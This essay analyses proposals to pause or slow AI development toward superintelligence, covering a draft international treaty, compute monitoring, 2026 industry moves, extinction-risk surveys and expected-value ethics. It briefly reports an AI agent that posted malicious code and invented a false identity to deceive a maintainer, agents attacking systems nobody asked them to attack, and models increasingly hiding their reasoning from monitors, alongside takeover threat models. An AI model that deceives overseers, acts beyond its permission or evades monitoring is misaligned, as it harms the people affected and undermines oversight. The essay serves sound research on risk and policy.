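Checking compliance is central to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The four lead authors, who work at MIRI, think bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies but consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous.

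Forecasters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These estimates may be too low. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

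The draft would also require developers to get approval and accept monitoring for training runs between 10^22 operations and the 10^24 ceiling. Runs below 10^22 would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues prefer limits that may prove too low, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would first find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. It would then track new chips from the few factories that can make them. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips to confirm that owners were running existing models rather than training new ones. Devices built into the chips might later do some of this monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored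 facility.

By a rough calculation, 16 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would reach the lower limit in about a week but would need about two years to reach the ceiling. A small group could therefore cheat on medium-sized training runs but would have trouble secretly training a very large model.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If they halved the computing needed each year, after ten years a training run at the ceiling would produce a model that now takes about a thousand times as much computing. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and anything that would make violations harder to detect. This is the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a researcher can write down a new idea without a data center. Scher and colleagues cite restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as a precedent, but those fields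 never had anything like AI's commercial appeal.

The drafters say that under the agreement people would go without beneficial AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and investors would lose money. They also see some danger of authoritarian abuse, though less than on the present course. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will to do so doesn't exist.

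A government that isn't ready for a ban could prepare for one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the necessary laws, institutions and monitoring equipment an "off switch." Building it would raise w without yet giving up any of AI's benefits. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low if countries build the switch and use it, and high if governments leave AI companies mostly alone or if the American government races to build superintelligence itself. These ratings are judgments, and the low one assumes that countries have already managed to cooperate, so the danger of trying to cooperate and failing has to be added separately.

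### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom gives 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. A campaign could cause some of these harms even if no pause follows. If people warn of disaster and none comes, the public may ignore later warnings. A campaign may convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and so intensify their competition. AI companies may unite against their critics and push out the researchers who worry most about safety. Some campaigners may turn to violence. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do good, such as attracting more money for safety research.

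A pause that is badly timed or has loopholes creates other dangers. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Regulators may impose paperwork that does not reduce the real danger. Development may move underground or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would move it into the military, where there may be less openness and less skill at making AI safe. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or accusations of cheating may lead to conflict between them.

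Even a pause that everyone obeys could go wrong. It might cause a recession that leaves people more inclined to fight over what they have. It would prolong exposure to dangers that better AI might have reduced, and the system that enforces it could become a tool of tyranny. Progress in chips and algorithms might also continue, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If the available computing power quadrupled every year, the first training run after a three-year pause could be 64 times as large as the last one before it. There is also the danger, discussed earlier, that the pause never ends.

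MIRI's draft addresses several of these problems. It restricts algorithm research as well as training, which should make the leap after a pause smaller, and its inspections are meant to prevent secret programs. But the more thoroughly governments monitor chips and research, the more powerful the enforcement system becomes, which makes another kind of failure more likely.

Bostrom calls these outcomes "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely or how bad any of them would be. They are good evidence that H is greater than zero, but Bostrom doesn't try to determine whether H is large enough to outweigh w × G.

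### Who imposes the pause

The dangers also depend on who pauses. Bostrom compares a leading company that uses up some of its lead, a government that imposes a moratorium, and countries that agree on a prohibition.

He finds the company's pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator or enforcement. If the reasons for caution are clear enough, the nearest competitor might agree to stop too. But with rivals so close behind, the pause may be too short to help much.

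A government can make everyone in its territory wait, but this increases the risk of pointless bureaucracy, military control, and what Bostrom calls a self-coup, in which leaders already in office seize more power. A government could instead allow superintelligence once it met safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but doubts that anyone could write precise enough standards. The Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition faces the same difficulty, because officials would have to decide what counts as scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe.

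An international prohibition with good inspections could prevent countries from continuing to develop superintelligence in their military laboratories. But enforcing it strictly might eventually lead to worldwide totalitarian rule, and if enforcement were weak, development would be left to the countries least willing to cooperate. A short pause agreed between the leading countries would reduce both dangers, but it would also give researchers less time to make AI safer.

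### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It gained 1,386 signatures, including that of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The letter warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, because no company or country wants to slow down alone, but it didn't ask for a pause itself. This is close to Barnett and Scher's idea of building an off switch first.

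Amodei (2026) went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reasons for the change were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

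In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The first official response was still a form of self-policing. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

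*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He wanted to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and he believed companies could build it safely. But a ban would also need inspectors and a government veto, so adopting his plan would make a later ban more feasible.

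Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. In Bostrom's terms, this is a leading company using up part of its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

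The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued. But the figure measures only the change in timing, and Anthropic's stated aim was to make this particular model safer and harder to steal. If that work succeeds, the delay could be worth much more than a three-day postponement.

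Waiting periods appear to do more. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Lifland expects that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Since both sets of estimates come from one model, their agreement adds little confidence.

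None of these measures would provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Lifland thinks even that would be too little, and that making the risk very small will take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks the driver should stop, and he likens Amodei's 14 days to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

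Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and their warnings. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that only large companies can afford. The charge fits compulsory audits better than the waiting period, which would mostly restrain the companies with the strongest models. By December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found "no new laws, no real enforcement."

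Some leaders and employees of AI companies supported slower or more limited development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training stronger models altogether. A pact would not do much good without inspectors. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and kept making biological weapons.

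## Whether estimates of AI extinction risk can bear the decision

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much extra time safety work needs. Each view depends on how dangerous a launch would be today and how quickly that danger would fall if people waited. Researchers have often surveyed opinion about the danger, but seldom about how fast it would fall.

### The tournament of 2022 and the survey of 2023

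In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage contest, held over four months and designed to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high, and months of argument did little to close the gap.

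The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 essay on slowing down AI, led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives three versions of its question about extinction, and each participant saw only one:

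- 1,321 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.
- A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome within 100 years. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%.
- A third group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause that outcome. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

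Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet mentioning loss of control doubled the median estimate. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more varied from about 41% to 51% depending on the wording. If a few extra words can move the answers that much, these surveys can't settle whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

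### Newer surveys

Later surveys have done more to explain the disagreement than to reduce it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. This weakens the case for deferring to AI researchers as a group. But it doesn't show that the worried experts are right, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

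Estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the 2023 question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk and the question specified "unimpeded" advances.

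In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the same question. The median was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text, including the human surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

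Some surveys ask about policy directly. In 2023, about a third of AI Impacts' participants thought slower AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two groups may differ, so opinion may have shifted less than it appears. These answers also combine views of the danger and the benefits, while the expected-value argument requires a separate estimate of each.

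### What the figures refer to

Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent warning in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, once led the American government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was a "high risk" of AI systems taking over within three years, and called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

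Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than extinction. A takeover that most existing people survive is very different from extinction for someone who counts only those people. But someone who cares about the long future may regard the two as almost equally bad, because either could permanently end human control of that future.

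Lists of famous people's estimates usually leave out these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Christiano at 46%, between Hinton at 10–20% and Yampolskiy at 99.9%, and warns that such figures use different dates, definitions and assumptions. Christiano's 46%, for example, comes from a 2023 post in which he estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

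Other estimates from AI company researchers appeared in 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that the estimate covers a ten-year period and assumes proper safeguards are missing. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

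| Source of estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | None | 5% (median) |
| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | No proper safeguards | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | None given | About 50% |
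| Christiano | Takeover | 3 years | Development at full speed | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

None of these estimates can go directly into the threshold formula, which uses the chance of catastrophe if somebody launches superintelligence. An estimate for 2100 also covers the possibility that nobody builds it by then. Suppose an expert puts AI extinction by 2100 at 3%, thinks only superintelligence could cause it, and gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by that date. The risk from launching it is then 6%. If the expert gives superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving, the same 3% implies a launch risk of 30%.

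Policy causes a similar problem. A forecaster might expect a 10% risk of extinction if governments slow development and a 50% risk if they don't, and think there is a 60% chance that they will slow it. The forecaster's overall estimate would then be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%, or 26%. But a government deciding whether to slow development needs the 10% and the 50%. The 26% would be misleading, because it already includes a guess about what the government will decide.

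### The risk now and the risk later

Christiano gives at least part of that comparison. He expects the risk to be lower if governments intervene, though still "exceptionally high." Most surveys don't include the comparison. In a useful survey, each expert would estimate the chance of catastrophe if developers launched superintelligence in, say, 2028, and then the chance if those developers spent five more years on safety first.

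A high estimate of the risk isn't enough to decide whether to wait, because the decision also depends on how much research would lower the risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 60% and expects ten years of research to make no difference. Another puts it at 5% and expects research to lower it to 2%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years changes the chance of success from 40% to 39.6% for the first person, and from 95% to 97% for the second. If the only choice is between launching now and launching in ten years, the first person should launch now and the second should wait.

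*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something close to the missing survey, in which American and Chinese experts would say which risks they expect and which remedies look most promising for each. The paper predicts many contradictory answers at first, but also that views will converge as the risks become more apparent. That convergence may come too late if the danger becomes apparent only when a system is already beyond control.

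### No record to check against

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but nobody can check it for forecasts of human extinction, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it did.

Survival is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, one who puts the chance of a takeover within three years at 50% and one who puts it at 1%. If three years pass at full speed without a takeover, the first forecaster still deserves about a third of our trust, having given that outcome a 50% chance. A takeover would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be able to act on it.

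Forecasters therefore look for smaller failures that might warn of larger ones. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes an example from Christiano's lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a software-sharing site. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a false second identity to defend the request as reasonable. The incident shows that a current system will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but not how often this happens or how likely a more capable system is to escalate from such deception to taking over the world. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about what will happen when AI systems design their own successors. If he is right, a figure such as 10% is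 someone's judgment rather than the output of a tested theory.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the same forecasters on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their records give no reason to prefer either group's estimate, 0.38% or 3%. Both groups did badly on AI. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%, and it did so in July 2025.

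In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd joined the forecasting panel LEAP in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

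Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The forecasts for several other tests were also close, although one for cybersecurity was 20 percentage points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect little effect on employment and total output so far.

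We can infer that people who underestimated AI's progress also underestimated its danger only if they thought the danger was low because they expected progress to be slow. A superforecaster who doubted that AI could do advanced mathematics before 2050 should now raise any risk estimate that relied on this doubt. But someone may have answered 0.38% because killing every human is very difficult, or because they expected people to control even very capable systems, and test scores are little evidence about either. Still, the record of underestimated progress gives everyone a reason to distrust estimates that depend on having plenty of time.

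### Whether waiting buys safety

The choice between launching now and later depends more on the rate of safety progress than on the size of the risk. Without safety progress, there is no reason to wait. In the earlier example that counted future generations, a 20% risk falling by 5% a year justified waiting 46 years. The best wait would be about 33 years if the risk started at 10% and about 60 if it started at 40%, so a fourfold difference in the estimated risk less than doubles the wait.

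Nobody has measured that rate. Three findings from late 2026 bear on it indirectly.

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AISI on December 2, 2026, reports that frontier models tested before release increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The models are also getting better at controlling, when asked to, what their written reasoning shows. In May, UK AISI had concluded that existing oversight largely worked but could weaken in more than twenty ways. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) now write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

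This is good evidence that one important protection gets worse as models improve. It doesn't show that the models have bad goals, or that the total risk is rising, since other protections might be improving. Waiting could still help, because monitoring gets worse when new kinds of models arrive, not simply as time passes. A pause in training stronger systems would keep monitorability roughly where it is today, but postponing only their deployment would not. Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and pausing afterward, on the assumption that researchers learn fastest by studying the finished system. The finding is a problem for this advice, because researchers would learn less from a system they could no longer monitor.

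On December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced a shift toward safety work that could produce results within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

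The announcement reports that one approach to safety is slower than its supporters hoped, which is evidence against rapid gains from a short pause, although another approach is producing usable tools within a year or two. But the 18-month limit reflects how little time the team expects to have. Researchers who could count on a twenty-year pause might reasonably return to the more ambitious project, so their choice under time pressure is poor evidence of what a long pause would achieve.

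METR, an independent evaluator, estimated on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also measures only capability, but what matters is whether safety research speeds up too.

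Suppose superintelligence would take six years at the old pace, and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. A 40% risk then falls to about 21% by launch. If capability research doubles its pace and safety research doesn't, the risk falls only to about 29%, because launch comes after three years. If both double, it still falls to about 21%. METR's finding makes the second case more worrying, because AI helps most with tasks that have clear measures of success, and it is hard to say clearly what a safe superintelligence would have to do.

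Security is a more predictable benefit of waiting. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent thieves from copying their work. He thinks this would take months, possibly six to 12, and admits that few people share his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Better security would make a later pause safer, because a rival could no longer steal the models and continue while their developer waited. It wouldn't ensure that a superintelligence had the right goals.

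### Deciding with a wide range of estimates

When experts disagree, we can average their estimates, but different averages can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose we should build superintelligence only if the risk is below 10%. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median estimate was 5%, which is low enough to build it, but their mean was 16.2%, which is too high. The mean is the better guide for a single yes-or-no decision by expected value if we trust everyone equally. For example, if one expert says 1%, another says 50%, and either is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is 25.5%. In a larger group, if slightly more than half said 1% and the rest said 50%, the median would be only 1%, even though the mean would still be about 25%.

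Some statisticians dispute even this and prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9% for the same two experts because it puts more weight on the confident low estimate. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that pooling answers about dates from AI Impacts' survey also involves several judgment calls. No formula removes an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI's progress in mathematics.

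It is often easier to ask how large the risk would have to be to change the decision. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, giving up superintelligence permanently is justified above a risk of 4.9% if AI brings only faster growth, and above 29% if it also halves the death rate. In Bostrom's simplest model, the threshold is 97%. A risk of 0.38% favors building under all three thresholds, and Yampolskiy's 99.9% favors abstaining under all three. Between 5% and 97%, where most recent estimates lie, the answer depends on which benefits people expect and how they value them, which more precise surveys of the risk wouldn't settle.

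*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the same method to countries. It works out how bad losing control of AI would have to be before a moratorium served a state's own interest, and argues that states may be closer to that point than is commonly assumed. Much of its evidence is growing concern among researchers and the public, and declarations at international summits. This evidence is relevant to what governments will do, but it can't show that the danger itself has passed the break-even point.

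A short pause can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. If the risk is 30%, a one-year wait has to lower it by only about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile for someone who counts future generations and expects a 0.1% background risk. For someone who counts only existing people, the wait has to lower the risk by about half a point at the actual death rate of 0.75% a year, or about 1.7 points at the rate Bostrom assumes. Suppose theft accounts for a twentieth of the 30%, and a year of security work would halve that part. That alone would lower the total risk by three-quarters of a point, enough to justify the year on the first two calculations.

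A pause can also be worth having for what people learn during it. The value of information is the difference between what a decision-maker can expect with the information and without it. Imagine a 40% risk today and a 90% chance that safety research is stuck for good. There is a 10% chance that ten years of work would cut the risk to 10%. Counting only existing people, with 0.75% of them dying each year, the options compare as follows:

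| Policy | Average chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 60.0% |
| Commit to waiting ten years | 58.4% |
| Wait one year, learn whether research works, then choose | 61.9% |

On these figures, a ten-year commitment is a mistake, but a one-year pause is worthwhile as long as the chance that research works is above about 2%. Even people who are very pessimistic about safety research can therefore have good reason to pause for a year to find out whether it works, provided that a year is long enough to tell.

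The evidence also has to be reliable. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a dangerous system can easily pass a single test, and a system that can hide its reasoning might pass many. If so, a year of reassuring results could leave people overconfident, and the pause would make a bad launch more likely.

Information also has no value for this decision unless somebody can act on it. Neither companies nor governments yet have what *Pacing the Frontier* calls "the option to buy time". If monitoring equipment and an international agreement would take two years to prepare, a clear warning one year before launch would come too late.

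## Whether expected value should decide the matter

Even if everyone agreed on the risk and could act on it in time, they would still have to decide how to weigh a chance of extinction against a chance of enormous benefits. Expected value is the usual method, but some of its results are hard to accept. It also leaves out whether the people at risk have agreed to the gamble.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

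In 2013 Bostrom wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The claim uses his cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10^−8, and multiplying the two gives 100 million lives. Someone who took this literally would let 99 million people die to raise humanity's chance of survival by one in 100 million. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians treating the claim as a guide to policy.

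As the earlier examples showed, this reasoning can justify launching superintelligence with almost no chance of success if the alternative is never to launch it. If people can launch it later, the same reasoning can justify a delay that leads to billions of deaths.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next, for a hundred years at 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of success by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

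Any general rule for weighing the chance of a good outcome against its value has one of three awkward consequences. Under a reckless rule, people should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Under a timid rule, there is a point at which they should refuse a slightly lower chance of success, however much larger the prize. Under the third kind of rule, every trade in a series can be an improvement even though the final result is no better than the starting point. Maximizing expected value is reckless unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

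Such a limit would greatly weaken the argument from astronomical waste. Suppose that no future, however vast, could be more than a thousand times as valuable as a billion years of human life on Earth. Giving up superintelligence permanently would then be better than launching it whenever the launch had less than a 0.1% chance of success, so Hunt's one-in-a-trillion odds would no longer justify building it.

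But if the total value of history has a limit, good lives in the past use up part of it. Whether to build superintelligence could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, considers this absurd. He thinks we should accept the reckless position, which he calls "fanaticism", although he finds it counterintuitive too.

Wilkinson doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when it had a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

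Wilkinson also rejects the idea of ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff. Its defenders argue that nobody can judge probabilities exactly, so people who may ignore an impossible outcome may also ignore a nearly impossible one. He replies that the same tolerance would apply to the cutoff, so people could ignore chances twice as large, then three times as large, and eventually all of them.

Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose someone refuses to give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one. The total value of either option also includes the value of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know little. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the certain benefit to reach any given total, so this person should prefer the gamble. Yet they know that they would lose this preference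 after years of archaeology, whatever it uncovered. Wilkinson thinks it is better to accept fanaticism than to be this inconsistent, though he admits that we may know enough about some past events, such as those in ancient Egypt, to avoid the problem. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) also argues that nobody can consistently reject fanaticism in every case, but adds that an argument for even a weak version of fanaticism needs much more contentious premises.

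These arguments don't show that humanity should risk its survival on a gamble that is unlikely to succeed. One common defense of expected value is that it works well over many decisions. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few decisions to expect a very unlikely gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so their gains and losses average out. That reply is weak here because launching superintelligence is one gamble for everybody, and failure could leave nobody to try again. The reply might still hold if the universe contains infinitely many other decision-makers, which Wilkinson considers plausible.

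Beckstead and Thomas also point out that reckless people must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. Launching superintelligence and banning it each have some tiny chance of leading to an infinitely good future. Nobody knows which chance is larger, and the decision would then depend on that.

Most of the debate about superintelligence, however, doesn't involve such tiny probabilities. In the earlier example, a 46-year wait raised the chance of success by 13.6 percentage points, and about 2.9 billion people died during it. If every life counts equally, the wait is worthwhile if success would lead to more than about 21 billion further lives, which is fewer than three for each person alive today.

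Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls considering future generations an "impractical detour," because an AI that might kill everyone alive by 2030 is reason enough to act. But Bostrom's 2026 models show that counting only living people can favor an early launch even at high risk. The argument for acting may therefore depend on counting future people, though not astronomical numbers of them.

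### Disliking risk

People may also turn down gambles that they have a good chance of winning. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, choosing between two nature reserves. She is certain to see 49 new species at one and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at the other. The second reserve has a slightly higher expected value, 50 species, but choosing the first seems rational. Diminishing returns can't explain this, because Sheila enjoys every new species equally.

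The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for Sheila's choice. It gives each person a function, R, that describes their attitude to risk. For a gamble with two outcomes:

Risk-weighted value = worse outcome + R(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected value. If R(x) = x², a 50% chance of the better outcome has a weight of 25%. The second reserve is then worth 25 species to Sheila, so she should choose the first.

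If catastrophe has a value of zero, launching superintelligence is worth R(1 − p) × S, where p is the probability of catastrophe, S is the value of success, and R adjusts probabilities for a person's attitude to risk. If forgoing superintelligence guarantees a value of F, maximizing expected value favors launching when p is below 1 − F/S. For someone whose R(x) is x², that threshold falls to 1 − √(F/S).

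| Value of forgoing and of success | Threshold by expected value | Threshold if R(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 40 and 1,400 (Bostrom's simplest model) | 97% | 83% |

Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for giving up superintelligence. But if the only possible outcomes are success and extinction, it doesn't affect the choice between launch dates, because everyone should prefer a 93.6% chance of success to an 80% chance.

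Pettigrew's main argument adds an outcome worse than extinction. He considers four futures:

- a billion years of very happy lives, worth 10^19 units
- a mediocre or shorter future, worth 10^13
- extinction within a century, worth a million
- a billion years of misery, worth −10^19

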